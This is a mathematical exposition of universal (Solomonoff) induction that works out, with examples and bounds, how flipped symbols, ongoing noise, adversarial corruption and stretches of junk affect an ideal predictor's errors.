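# Corrupted training sequences and universal induction: what bad data costs an ideal learner

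## Universal prediction and the ways its data can be corrupted

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. It describes an ideal learner that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next symbol before seeing it. Ray Solomonoff published the theory in 1964, and many authors call it Solomonoff induction. The learner considers every explanation that a computer program could express and gives shorter ones more weight. The theory's standard theorems show that the learner makes few errors on any data that a computable process generates, but they assume that it reads exactly what the process produced. Real records contain mistakes, stretches of junk and sometimes forgeries, which raises the question of how much of the guarantee still holds for such data.

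Take a small case. A process prints 0 and 1 in turn, for ever, and a learner has read sixteen symbols:

0101011101010101

Suppose a learner has seen the sequence 0101011101010101, which alternates except that the seventh symbol is 1 instead of 0. Most people would predict 0 for the seventeenth symbol and treat the misplaced 1 as an error. But the data rule out strict alternation, which gave that 1 probability zero. Several other hypotheses remain possible: alternation with a single exception at the seventh symbol, alternation with occasional random errors, a repeating sixteen-symbol block that includes the misplaced 1, and a fair coin. All except the coin favour 0 for the next symbol, but the repeating block predicts another misplaced 1 at the twenty-third. A theory of prediction has to determine how much weight each hypothesis deserves, and universal induction does this by counting bits.

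The clean source, written μ, is the process the learner has to predict. The training sequence is whatever the learner has read so far. Corruption is any difference between that sequence and the one the clean source would have produced.

### Log loss, description length and the universal mixture

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a critical survey of the theory, takes the basic problem to be one-step prediction, repeated without end. At each step, the predictor p assigns a probability to each possible next symbol given the past x, and is then given the symbol that occurred. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that classification and curve fitting can also be rephrased as sequence prediction.

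Predictions are usually scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit for a symbol given probability ½, two bits for probability ¼, and infinite for a symbol the predictor had ruled out. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols, so the losses add up to −log₂ p(x). On the sixteen symbols above, the fair coin has a loss of 16 bits. An alternating process that produces the wrong symbol one time in ten has a loss of about 5.6 bits, 3.3 of them from the one wrong symbol, while strict alternation has an infinite loss because it rules that symbol out.

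The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object, also called its description length, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on some fixed universal computer. A string of a million alternating symbols has a very short program, while a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the list itself. For a source μ, the program must compute the probabilities μ(x) that the source gives to strings x. Programs must be self-delimiting, so no program is the beginning of another. This ensures that the numbers 2^(−K) add up to at most 1 and can serve as weights.

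The universal mixture M then gives each string x the weighted sum of the probabilities that all computable sources give it:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), summed over the sources ν.

Every extra bit of description halves a source's weight. There is another way to arrive at nearly the same M, which is to feed the universal computer random coin flips as its program and ask how often the output begins with x. Rathmanner and Hutter explain why the two definitions agree up to a constant factor. To predict, the learner divides: the probability of symbol a after x is M(xa)/M(x). (Strictly, the sum runs over a somewhat wider class than ordinary probability distributions, because a program may print x and then fall silent. Some authors rescale the predictions so that they add up to 1.)

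After each symbol, a learner predicting with M multiplies every source's weight by the probability that source gave to the symbol, then rescales the weights. A source that gave the symbol probability zero permanently loses all its weight. Strict alternation lost its weight this way at the seventh symbol of the example, although it describes the clean source perfectly.

### The K(μ) ln 2 bound

The theory's main guarantee takes three short steps. M is a sum of nonnegative terms, and one of them belongs to μ, so for every string x

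M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, call this kind of dominance the most important property of a mixture, and indeed nearly everything else follows from it. Now take minus the logarithm of both sides:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ).

The left side is the learner's total log loss, and the right side is the loss of a forecaster who knew μ from the start, plus K(μ). Not knowing the source therefore adds at most K(μ) bits to the learner's total loss, however long the sequence is. Sterkenburg stresses that a bound of this form holds for every individual sequence, whatever its source.

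Only the last step needs an assumption about the data. Suppose the symbols really do come from μ, and average over what μ might produce. The learner's expected excess loss is then the relative entropy between μ and M, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In natural-logarithm units it is never smaller than the summed squared gaps between their predictions, an inequality that Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state as a lemma. Hence

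Σₜ E Σₐ (M(a | past) − μ(a | past))² ≤ K(μ) ln 2,

where t runs over time steps, a over the possible next symbols, and E averages over pasts. The factor ln 2, about 0.693, converts bits into natural units. The left side is the cumulative error. Since the right side does not grow with time, the gaps have to shrink towards zero.

The constant varies from paper to paper, but the differences don't affect the argument. Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, and Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, give half this figure because they count the gap for only one of the two symbols in a binary alphabet. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, write the same half as k ln √2 for a source with a k-bit program, and add a constant that covers differences in the definition of M.

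Suppose the source prints one fixed infinite sequence whose shortest program has 100 bits. The source gives probability 1 to everything that happens, so its own loss is zero and the learner's total log loss is at most 100 bits, or 69.3 natural units. If p is the probability the learner gives to the correct symbol, then 1 − p is at most −ln p, so the sum of 1 − p over the whole infinite run is at most about 69. A learner that guesses at random according to its own probabilities can therefore expect at most about 69 wrong guesses. If it always names the likelier symbol instead, each wrong guess means that the correct symbol had probability ½ or less and added at least one bit of loss, so there can be at most 100 wrong guesses.

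Chernov and colleagues remark that M is too general to allow useful statements about its accuracy at a particular step, and so about when those errors fall. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, the probability that M gives to a zero after n ones in a row is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This probability is always positive, and it is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093 because the round number has a shorter description.

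### What the bound takes for granted

No program can compute M. We can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but we never know how close we are, and the predictions M(a | x) can't be approximated even in this one-sided way. A cleverer definition would not solve the problem, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, which an opponent can build by running the predictor and contradicting its predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter still defend M as a gold standard, comparable to perfect play in chess. Sterkenburg is sceptical because, for a suitable choice of universal computer, any working algorithm counts as an approximation to M. This is a fair objection to using M as a guide for designing algorithms, but it has less force in the study of bad data, where we can use the ideal learner to see how much harm the data do when computing power is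 unlimited.

Switching to a different universal computer changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a rival machine can achieve lower log loss than the universal predictor on particular sequences, but by at most the number of bits it takes to describe the rival on the predictor's own machine. Solomonoff considered the freedom to choose the machine useful, because a researcher can build in prior knowledge by giving helpful concepts short names. On a short sequence, though, the fixed number of bits can outweigh everything else. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short string, one can choose a machine that predicts any desired continuation, so the theory does not strictly require the answer 0 in the sixteen-symbol example, but one expects it on a reasonable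 machine.

They add that the dependence on the version of M fades as the sequence grows. Sterkenburg reports that for any two versions of M, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Both claims can be true despite the apparent conflict. If the data come from a computable source, every version of M converges to that source's probabilities with probability one, so the versions also converge to each other. Sterkenburg's sequences have probability zero under every computable source, but an opponent who chooses the symbols does not have to draw them from such a source.

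Corruption most strains the assumption that the *observed* data come from a computable source. Dominance and its logarithmic form hold for every string, corrupted or not. But if μ is strict alternation, the logarithmic form bounds the learner's loss on the sixteen symbols only by K(μ) plus infinity, because μ gives the corrupted sequence probability zero. A useful bound requires another source that fits the data as they stand. One such source is alternation together with a patch, which describes where and how the observed sequence departs from the clean one. The length of the patch in bits then enters the bound. In general, if the observed stream comes from any computable source ν, the learner's cumulative error relative to ν is at most K(ν) ln 2.

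Solomonoff's own example of an awkward stream has the same structure. Someone asks the learner questions about algebra until its errors are small, then switches without warning to linguistics. The theorem still holds because a generator that can answer both sorts of question has a longer description than one that can answer only algebra questions, and this larger K raises the bound to allow for the new errors. Whether the larger bound is still useful depends on how much it grew, which depends on the kind of corruption.

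### Four questions about the corruption

The effect of corruption depends greatly on whether it stops. A program can list a finite number of altered symbols, so a computable source with finitely many alterations is still computable, and the total error relative to the altered sequence stays finite. The observed and clean streams are also identical after the last alteration. Neither guarantee holds if the corruption continues forever, and its effect then depends on what produces it.

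Corruption may come from chance, a pattern, or an opponent. If each symbol flips at random with some fixed computable probability, called the noise rate, the clean source and the noise together form one computable source with a slightly longer description. The same is true if a defect flips every tenth symbol. In both cases the bound applies to the combined source, and the learner comes to predict the corruption along with the signal. In poisoning, an opponent alters data to change what the learner predicts. These changes need not follow any rule that a short program, or any program at all, could reproduce.

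An opponent who fixes every alteration in advance is weaker than one who reads each prediction before choosing the next symbol. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, draw a similar distinction for datasets between oblivious adversaries, who can corrupt only the distribution from which the examples come, and adaptive ones, who look at the actual sample first. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved that for all types of corruption, handling an adaptive adversary instead of an oblivious one increases the required sample size by at most a polynomial factor. Their method is to collect a larger sample and run the original algorithm on a random part of it. This seems hard to apply to a stream, because a sequence predictor that discards random symbols from its past destroys the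 order it was trying to learn. The adaptive adversary in these papers also knows the sample, whereas the dangerous opponent of a sequence predictor knows the predictions.

The remaining question is what counts as a correct prediction, which causes more confusion than the other three combined. If a thermometer sometimes misreads, a forecaster can try to predict either tomorrow's reading or tomorrow's temperature, and a good forecast of one may be a poor forecast of the other.

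Suppose noise flips each symbol of the alternating source independently with probability 0.1. After a long run, the universal predictor gives a probability very close to 0.9 to the symbol the alternation calls for. That symbol's true probability in the observed stream is also 0.9. The squared gap between the two probabilities goes to zero, and the cumulative error stays finite. The predictor still incurs a log loss of about 0.47 bits per symbol, but so would a forecaster who knew the source and the noise exactly. In the clean signal, the next symbol is certain, so the same predictions are off by about 0.1 on each of the two symbols. This adds a squared error of about 0.02 at every step, and the total grows without limit. However, if the learner only has to name the more likely symbol, it does better on the clean signal, where it is eventually always right, than on the observed stream, where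 it is wrong one time in ten.

A learner that knows the noise rate ε can convert a forecast of the next observed symbol into a forecast of the next clean one. If the observed symbol will be 1 with probability q, and the flips are independent, the clean symbol will be 1 with probability (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is exactly 1. But the learner cannot determine ε from the stream alone. An alternating signal that a faulty recorder gets wrong one time in ten gives every observed string the same probability as a faithfully recorded source that departs from alternation one time in ten. No learner can tell the two apart, however much computing power it has. Whether a symbol that breaks the alternation is corruption or part of the signal depends on which process the learner is meant to predict.

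Research on prediction from noisy observations usually scores the predictor on the clean symbols. Weissman and Merhav (2004), in *Universal prediction of random binary sequences in a noisy environment*, study this setting for a predictor that sees only the noisy symbols. They show that when the noise acts on each symbol separately and by a fixed rule, some predictors reach the best possible long-run performance without knowing the distribution of the process. In special cases, such as symmetric flips with absolute error as the loss, the predictor need not know the noise distribution either. This is compatible with the example of the two recorders, because the best forecast under absolute error is the likelier symbol, and symmetric flips at a rate below one half do not change which symbol that is. *Sequential anomaly detection in the presence of noise and limited feedback* (2009) studies the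 harder task of using past noisy symbols to assign probabilities to the possible values of the next clean symbol. Its noise is random and memoryless, with the same distribution at every step, and the clean sequence may be anything.

The K(μ) ln 2 bound, by contrast, applies to the source of the symbols the learner actually reads. For the flipped alternating sequence, that source includes the noise, so the bound holds even though the forecasts of the clean signal stay off by 0.1 forever.

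## What each corrupted symbol costs a universal predictor

The clean source μ combined with a patch is also a computable source, so the standard bound applies to it, with K(μ) increased by the length of the patch. For a binary sequence, the patch can be a list of the positions of the symbols to invert. The figures below are calculated here from the standard bounds, except those attributed to a named author.

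### The price of a few flips

Suppose errors flip k of the first n symbols of a binary sequence. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k positions out of n, so a number of log₂ C(n,k) bits picks out the right choice. To decode that number the program also needs n and k themselves. Altogether

K(patched source) ≤ K(μ) + log₂ C(n,k) + K(n,k) + a constant,

where the constant covers the instructions for applying the patch and depends on the universal computer.

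Specifying which ten of 1,000 symbols were flipped takes about 78 bits, or 8 per flip. Listing the ten positions in order would take about 100 bits, but the order is irrelevant, and dropping it saves log₂ 10!, or about 22 bits. Ten flips among 1,000,000 symbols take about 178 bits, or 18 per flip. Doubling the length of the record adds one bit per flip. The K(n,k) term is smaller. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives an upper bound on K(n) of log₂ n plus twice the logarithm of log n, up to a constant. This puts K(n,k) at no more than about 23 bits in the first case and 35 in the second, and less for numbers as round as these.

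Corruption adds modestly to the limit on wrong guesses. For a fixed sequence with a 100-bit program, ten flips in the first 1,000 symbols raise the earlier limit from 100 to 178, plus K(n,k) and the constant. These are wrong guesses about the observed record, and the learner will make one at most of the ten flips, because an orderly past gives no clue to where a flip will occur. The rest of the increase allows for errors caused by the learner's uncertainty after each flip.

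The learner incurs the loss for the patch gradually, as the flips arrive. After a simple past, as the example of the long run of ones showed, M gives a surprise at step n a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), a loss of about K(n) bits. Hutter proves this by bounding the probability from below and above. The lower bound comes from taking every program that prints the past and modifying it to print the wrong symbol at step n, which adds about K(n) bits to its length. The upper bound is 2^(2Km − K(n)), up to a constant factor, where Km is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with the unbroken sequence. When that program is short, the two bounds are close, so a lone flip in a simple sequence adds about K(n) bits of loss, and K(n) is at least log₂ n for most n.

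The argument does not require the errors to be flips. With an alphabet of 256 symbols, the patch must also specify each replacement, at about 8 bits apiece. If the recorder misses one symbol of the alternating sequence, every later symbol in the record disagrees with the clean sequence at the same position. Half a million symbols may be wrong as a result, yet the patch only has to give the position of the gap, which takes about 20 bits in a record of a million. The bound depends on the length of the shortest description of the damage, and the number of damaged positions can be a poor guide to that length. For the same reason, flips that follow a simple rule need no longer a description than the rule itself.

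### When a flip costs less than its place in the patch

When the clean source is deterministic, even a better learner mostly can't avoid this cost. Flipping k of the n symbols can produce C(n,k) different records, and the probabilities that any predictor assigns to them add up to at most 1. Fewer than one in 1,024 of these records can therefore have a probability above 1,024/C(n,k). On all the others, the predictor's total log loss is at least log₂ C(n,k) − 10. For ten flips in 1,000 symbols, the loss is at least about 68 bits on more than 99.9% of the possible flip patterns, even for a predictor that is given the clean sequence and the number of flips.

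The analysis changes when the clean sequence is itself complex. Kozachinskiy and Vereshchagin (2026), in *Maximal Kolmogorov Complexity in a Hamming Ball*, ask how complex a string of n bits can become if an editor may change up to r of them. (Their version of description length agrees with K up to a term of order log n.) The answer depends on the string as well as on its complexity. If V(r) is the number of ways to change at most r bits, an editor can raise a string of complexity c to complexity at most c + log₂ V(r), which is the patch bound again. A codeword from an error-correcting code can reach this limit, because the damaged word still determines both the original word and the errors, so any description of the damaged word also describes both.

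At the other extreme is a string made mostly of 0s with 1s scattered at random. A flip there usually adds another 1 that can't be distinguished from the original 1s, so the complexity rises by less than the length of the patch. Kozachinskiy and Vereshchagin prove that this is the smallest possible rise, and that every value between the two extremes also occurs, up to logarithmic terms. For a clean string of very low complexity, the extremes coincide. An alternating sequence, for example, has no irregularities that a flip could be mistaken for, so the flips that raise complexity most add the full length of the patch.

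*Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension* (Posobin and Shen, 2018) treats the corresponding question for chance errors. Suppose an n-bit string has complexity H(p)·n, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p, and noise flips each bit independently with probability τ. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, the noisy string has complexity at least H(p + τ − 2pτ)·n, up to a lower-order term. The noise can raise the complexity by at most H(τ)·n, again up to a lower-order term.

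By these formulas, randomly flipping 1% of the bits in a string with half the maximal complexity (p = 0.11) raises its complexity from 0.5 bits per symbol to between 0.523 and 0.581. A flip adds less than a third as much complexity to the most absorbent string as to a codeword. These figures apply to very long strings. At a million symbols, the theorem's error term, of order √n (log n)^(3/2), could still be as large as the effect.

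### Flips that never stop

If the noise continues forever, flipping each symbol independently with probability ε, a record of n symbols contains about εn flips, and the patch takes about n·H(ε) bits. At a rate of 1%, H(ε) is 0.081, so the patch for a million symbols takes about 81,000 bits, and the second million adds as many again. The resulting limit on errors grows in proportion to the record, so it is of little use.

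M also contains a hypothesis with no list of errors, in which the learner sees the clean source through a noisy channel. Its program computes the clean source's probabilities and adjusts them for a chance ε that each symbol is inverted. The program's length is K(μ) + K(ε) bits plus a constant, however long the record becomes.

The channel hypothesis and the patch need nearly the same number of bits to account for past data, so their fit to the past does not explain why the channel hypothesis prevails. On 1,000 symbols with ten flips, a 1% channel loses 6.64 bits at each flip and 0.0145 bits at each of the other 990 symbols, or 80.8 bits in all. The patch needs 77.8 bits, plus K(n,k). On a million symbols with 10,000 flips, the corresponding difference is only about 8 bits out of 81,000.

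The patch and channel hypotheses differ in how they treat future errors. A patch that lists only the errors so far predicts that there will be no more. It gives the next flip probability zero, so it loses all its weight when that flip comes. Some longer patches in the mixture happen to list the next flips correctly, but each needs still more bits to do so and therefore started with less weight. The channel hypothesis loses 6.64 bits at the flip and remains in the mixture.

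The learner keeps losing H(ε) bits per symbol, as would a forecaster who knew the clean sequence and the noise rate. The learner's expected total loss always stays less than K bits above that forecaster's, where K is now the description length of the noisy source.

The noise rate can be any number between 0 and 1, even an uncomputable one. Hutter shows that M's expected excess loss is at most that of any computable mixture over a continuous range of sources, plus the mixture's description length. A mixture over all possible noise rates has to learn one unknown number from the data, which adds roughly ½ log₂ n bits after n symbols, or about 10 bits after a million, so the excess grows very slowly.

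### Naming the clean symbol

These bounds apply to predictions of the observed stream. If the learner only has to name the clean symbol, and flips occur less than half the time, it can name the symbol to which it assigns the higher probability of being observed. To see how often it will be wrong, suppose the clean source produces one fixed sequence.

At every step, the true probability that the observed symbol matches the clean one is 1 − ε. The learner names the wrong clean symbol only if it gives the right one a probability of ½ or less. Its forecast is then off by at least ½ − ε on each of the two symbols. Since relative entropy in natural units is never smaller than the summed squared gaps, each wrong naming contributes at least

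2(½ − ε)² = (1 − 2ε)²/2

to the total relative entropy. But the expected total can't exceed K ln 2. Dividing one by the other, the expected number of wrong namings over the whole infinite run is at most

2K ln 2 / (1 − 2ε)².

With K = 100 this gives about 217 at ε = 0.1 and 3,466 at ε = 0.4.

The squared gap is easy to work with, but it makes the limit slightly looser than necessary. The exact relative entropy between a forecast of 1 − ε and a forecast of ½ is 1 − H(ε) bits, and it is larger for forecasts below ½. Using this value instead gives a limit of K/(1 − H(ε)), which at ε = 0 equals the 100 wrong guesses found earlier for a noiseless source.

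| Noise rate ε | Limit from the squared gap | Limit from the exact relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 144 | 109 |
| 0.1 | 217 | 188 |
| 0.25 | 555 | 530 |
| 0.4 | 3,466 | 3,442 |
| 0.45 | 13,863 | 13,840 |

(All figures assume K = 100 and are limits on the expected number of wrong namings.)

The second form also helps explain why the limit grows without bound as ε approaches one half. The quantity 1 − H(ε) is the capacity of a channel that flips bits at rate ε, meaning the largest number of bits per symbol that can be sent through it reliably. The learner has at most K bits to find out about the source, and each observed symbol provides at most 1 − H(ε) of them. Near one half, the capacity is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between ε and ½, so halving that distance makes the limit about four times as large. At exactly one half, the observed symbols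 are fair coin tosses whatever the clean sequence is, so no amount of data helps. Above one half they become informative again, but the more likely observed symbol is now the wrong prediction for the clean one.

Results for a related problem suggest that the divergence is a fact about noise, not just about this way of bounding its effect. In *Robust Online Classification*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2023) study a learner that has to label a series of items. An opponent picks the items, and one rule from a known finite list fixes the true labels. The learner sees only noisy labels but is scored on the true ones. When there are two labels and noise flips them at a rate of at most ε, the learner's expected number of wrong labels is at most 2 ln N/(1 − 2ε)², where N is the number of rules on the list. This bound does not depend on the length of the series. With 2^100 rules, ln N equals 100 ln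 2, and the bound is the same 217 at ε = 0.1.

They also prove a lower bound that grows in the same way near ε = 1/2, up to a constant factor. They build a list of rules that amounts to log N independent yes-or-no questions, and put each question to the learner many times in a row. Until about 1/(1 − 2ε)² noisy answers to a question have come in, no learner can reliably tell "yes" from "no", so any learner will often be wrong. The same construction works for sequences. Suppose a clean source prints 100 arbitrary bits, each repeated a million times. Its program is little more than 100 bits long, but at the start of every block the learner has to work out the new bit through the noise. For most choices of the 100 bits, any learner will name the wrong bit on the order of K/(1 − 2ε)² times.

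The classification result is stronger in one respect, because it lets an opponent change the noise rate at each step, as long as the rate never exceeds a fixed limit below one half. Wu and colleagues give the learner that limit in advance and have it average only over rules seen through a channel with that much noise. The universal predictor averages over everything computable, and their proof does not apply to it as it stands. If the noise rate can come arbitrarily close to one half at some steps, even their learner no longer has a fixed limit on its errors, and the number of errors can grow with the length of the series, though more slowly than the series itself.

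A steady noise rate also gives a tighter error bound when the score depends on the observed symbols. Hutter's general theorem bounds how many more wrong guesses the universal predictor makes than a forecaster who knows the source, and this bound grows like the square root of the forecaster's errors. For K = 100, ε = 0.1 and a million symbols, it is about 5,300 extra errors. But with a fixed noise rate, naming the wrong clean symbol only raises the chance of an observed error from ε to 1 − ε, so 217 wrong namings add at most 217 × 0.8, or about 173 errors, however long the sequence. The general bound is looser because it also covers sources whose two symbols are nearly equally likely, which a fixed noise rate rules out.

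Hutter describes a betting game to which the same reasoning applies. A dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with two black and four white, and chooses between them each round by a fixed rule. The player stakes $3 and receives $5 for naming the right colour. The dealer's rule corresponds to the clean sequence, and the dice act as a noisy channel with ε = 1/3. A player who knew the rule would gain 33 cents a round on average. Hutter's bound guarantees a player using the universal predictor an expected profit after about 330 K ln 2 rounds, or roughly 23,000 for K = 100. He attributes the large constant to the noise.

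Much of the apparent effect of noise comes from using the general-purpose bound. The player loses an expected $1.67 each time they misjudge which die is in use, and the formula above limits such misjudgements to 18 K ln 2. The player is therefore guaranteed an expected profit after 90 K ln 2 rounds, about 6,200. Noise still delays profit considerably in this game, but less than the first calculation implies.

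### Flips that are neither few nor random

Corruption can also fall between these cases, with too many flips for a short patch and no random mechanism behind them. There is then no distribution over which to take the averages used above. The logarithmic form of dominance still applies, because it holds on every individual sequence. The learner's log loss exceeds that of any computable source ν by at most K(ν) bits, or K(ν) ln 2 in natural units, so we can compare it with the most favourable ν. Suppose someone flips 10,000 of the first million symbols of a simple sequence, choosing them by any method, and take ν to be the 1% channel. The channel's loss depends only on the number of flips, so it is about 80,800 bits wherever they fall, compared with a million bits for a learner that treats the sequence as coin tosses. M's loss is at most K(ν) bits more than the channel's, and some regularity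 in the placement of the flips will reduce it.

This bound is weaker as a limit on wrong guesses. Each wrong guess about the observed symbol adds at least one bit to the total loss, so with K = 100 the predictor can make at most about 80,900 wrong guesses. Somebody who ignored the flips and always guessed the clean symbol would be wrong only 10,000 times.

The bound also does not guarantee that M's predictions approach those of ν. When ν generates the data, the expected excess loss at each step is never negative, so if the total is finite, the expected excess per step must approach zero. On a single sequence, however, positive and negative excesses can cancel. Suppose ν gives each symbol probability ½, while a learner gives the symbol that occurs probability 0.6 at odd steps and 0.417 at even steps. Over each pair of steps, the learner's two probabilities multiply to 0.25, the same as ν's.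 Its total loss therefore stays within a fraction of a bit of ν's, although its predictions are always off by at least 0.08.

Chernov and colleagues point out that M itself can oscillate around the true probabilities in this way, even on a sequence that is Martin-Löf random for the source. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if M's probability for its initial segments never exceeds μ's by more than some constant factor. On such a sequence, dominance bounds the ratio of M to μ from below, and the definition bounds it from above. Even so, *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007) proves that for at least one version of M, there is a computable source μ and a sequence random for μ on which M's predictions do not converge to μ's. The paper leaves open whether this is true of every version of M.

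Independent random flips will almost surely never produce such a sequence, an assurance that is lacking when someone chooses the flips.

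## Recovering after a corrupted past

Suppose a faulty recorder writes junk for the first l symbols and is then repaired, so that every later symbol comes from the clean source. The learner doesn't know about the repair. A patch for this record may need as many as l bits, so the patch argument allows for l extra bits of loss, but it doesn't determine how many of them occur after the repair. Chernov and colleagues prove that very few of them do. As before, worked examples without a named author are new calculations.

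### A million symbols of junk

Write x for the past, l for its length and y for any stretch of future symbols. The basic result is a bound that depends on the length of the past:

log₂ (μ(y|x) / M(y|x)) ≤ K(μ|x) + K(l) + a constant,

where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when it can also read x. The left side is the number of bits by which the learner's loss on y exceeds the loss of a forecaster who knows μ. The inequality holds for every past and every future. Averaging over the futures that the clean source might produce gives a limit on the cumulative error still to come, which is (K(μ|x) + K(l)) ln 2 plus a constant.

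The proof uses a predictor that restarts. For the first l symbols it copies M. It then drops its old weights and begins a new mixture of all sources, giving each source ν the weight 2^(−K(ν|x)). Apart from the number l, the instructions are always the same, so this predictor is itself one of the sources in M, with a weight of about 2^(−K(l)). Dominance then gives, up to a constant factor,

M(xy) ≥ 2^(−K(l)) · M(x) · 2^(−K(μ|x)) · μ(y|x).

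Dividing by M(x), the probability of the junk, and taking logarithms gives the theorem. M(x) cancels, so the result does not depend on how improbable the junk was.

Chernov and colleagues estimate that K(l) is at most 2 log₂ l, again up to a constant. For a million junk symbols this is 40 bits, and the sharper estimate used earlier for K(n) gives 29. Without corruption, the learner makes at most 100 wrong guesses on a fixed clean sequence with a 100-bit program. After a million junk symbols, it makes at most about 140 more wrong guesses, plus the constant. This limit excludes losses during the junk, which may have reached a million bits. The bound holds for every x, so an opponent with full knowledge of the learner could write the junk, as long as the junk eventually ends. To add another 40 bits to the bound, the opponent would have to write about a trillion symbols.

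The added loss is small because the learner only has to discover when the junk ended. Suppose the junk consists of fair coin tosses and strict alternation follows. The hypothesis that the tosses continue forever loses one bit at every clean symbol. The hypothesis that the tosses stop at step l and alternation follows starts with a weight lower by about 40 bits plus the length of the short description of alternation, but it loses nothing once the junk is over. It overtakes the coin hypothesis after forty-odd clean symbols.

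A past that still carries information about the source lowers the other term, K(μ|x). Chernov and colleagues give the example of a source that repeats the same 512-by-512-pixel picture, in 24-bit colour, forever. A typical picture takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the original bound allows millions of errors. After the picture has been shown once, K(μ|x) is a small constant, and so is the number of remaining errors.

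Damaged past data can also lower K(μ|x). Suppose the source repeats an arbitrary block of 1,000 bits, and before the repair the learner saw a single copy with ten flipped bits. A program that reads this copy needs only the positions of the flips, about 78 bits plus some smaller terms, to recover the block. If the copy had been junk unrelated to the block, K(μ|x) would be about 1,000 bits. If the learner saw three damaged copies, and no position was wrong in more than one of them, a majority vote at each position recovers the block, and K(μ|x) is again a small constant.

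### When the clean source rules out the past

The conditional probability μ(y|x) is μ(xy) divided by μ(x), which is zero divided by zero if the clean source could never have produced x. For a deterministic source, one flip is enough to cause this. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov and Hutter, 2005) stated the theorem for all pasts without dealing with this case. The 2007 paper adds the convention that every source comes with one fixed, computable choice of conditional probabilities. The choice is free where μ(x) is zero, and the paper gives the example of treating every future as equally likely.

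With that choice the theorem is true but useless for studying corruption. After one flip in an alternating sequence, it would compare the learner's forecasts with those for a fair coin, although the clean source goes on alternating. The useful choice is the clean source's behavior after step l. For a fixed sequence, this is the rest of the sequence. For a random source whose future depends on its past, we average the future probabilities over all possible clean pasts, since the learner never saw the clean past. The probability of y is then the sum of μ(uy) over all strings u of length l. In both cases a program can compute the probabilities from μ and l, and it can read l from the past x, so their description length given x is at most K(μ) plus a constant. Chernov and colleagues remark that the length bound only requires a description of these future probabilities, so their proof covers this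 choice.

Averaging changes which forecaster the universal predictor is compared with. Suppose the source tosses 1,000 coins at the start and then repeats the results forever, and junk hides the first copy. Even a forecaster who knows μ then has to learn the block from later copies. Under the bound, the universal predictor does nearly as well as this forecaster, but it may not match one who saw the clean past.

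### Finding the end of the junk

Chernov and colleagues show that no better proof can remove the K(l) term. Suppose a computable source μ gives every finite sequence a positive probability. A program can build a past by finding, at each step, a symbol to which μ gives a probability above 0.48 and writing down the other one. This sequence is computable, so M learns it and gives a departure at step l a probability of only about 2^(−K(l)). If the symbols start to come from μ at step l, the departure has a probability of at least 0.48. The learner's expected excess loss on that symbol is then at least K(l)/3 in natural units, or 0.48 K(l) bits, less a constant. The K(l) term is therefore within a factor of about two of the best possible for such pasts.

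For a fair coin, a run of l heads has the same effect, because M assigns a high probability to the run continuing, as in the earlier example of a long run of ones.

For many other pasts the term is larger than necessary. Instead of counting to l, the restarting predictor can follow any rule that identifies the end of the junk using only symbols it has already read. Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, study how many bits such a rule takes. They compare the rule to telling a driver which exit to take from a long road. "The Nth exit" takes about log N bits, whereas "the first exit after the first bridge" takes a fixed number of bits however far away the bridge is. They don't allow "the last exit before the bridge", because the driver would have to turn off before seeing the bridge.

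A recorder might print a distinctive code when an engineer restarts it. The rule "start again after the first restart code" is short, and if it replaces the count of junk symbols in the proof, the bound no longer depends on the length of the junk. A million zeros contain no such marker. Andreev and colleagues show that on any computable sequence, the rule for stopping after n symbols takes as many bits to describe as the number n itself, up to a constant.

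They also show that landmarks are scarce. On any infinite record, fewer than 2^b stopping points have a rule shorter than b bits, so at most about one in a thousand of the first million stopping points has a rule shorter than 10 bits. If the junk ends at an arbitrary moment, the learner's penalty is therefore usually close to log₂ l.

Forty extra bits matter little when the learner sees every symbol, but they can matter a lot when it is told only whether its guess was right. Chernov and colleagues point out that error bounds in such problems can grow like 2^K instead of K, and an extra term of 2 log₂ l bits then multiplies the bound by l².

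### How typical the past looks

The length bound makes the same allowance for a million good symbols as for a million bad ones. To tell them apart, Chernov and colleagues use the randomness deficiency of the past,

d(x) = log₂ (M(x) / μ(x)).

The deficiency is the number of bits by which the learner's loss so far is lower than that of a forecaster who knew μ. It is never below −K(μ), up to an additive constant. If the data were really sampled from μ, the chance that the deficiency reaches d bits is at most 2^(−d), so it is rarely large. If the clean source is a fair coin and the record shows 1,000 heads in a row, the forecaster has lost 1,000 bits and the learner only a few, so the deficiency is close to 1,000.

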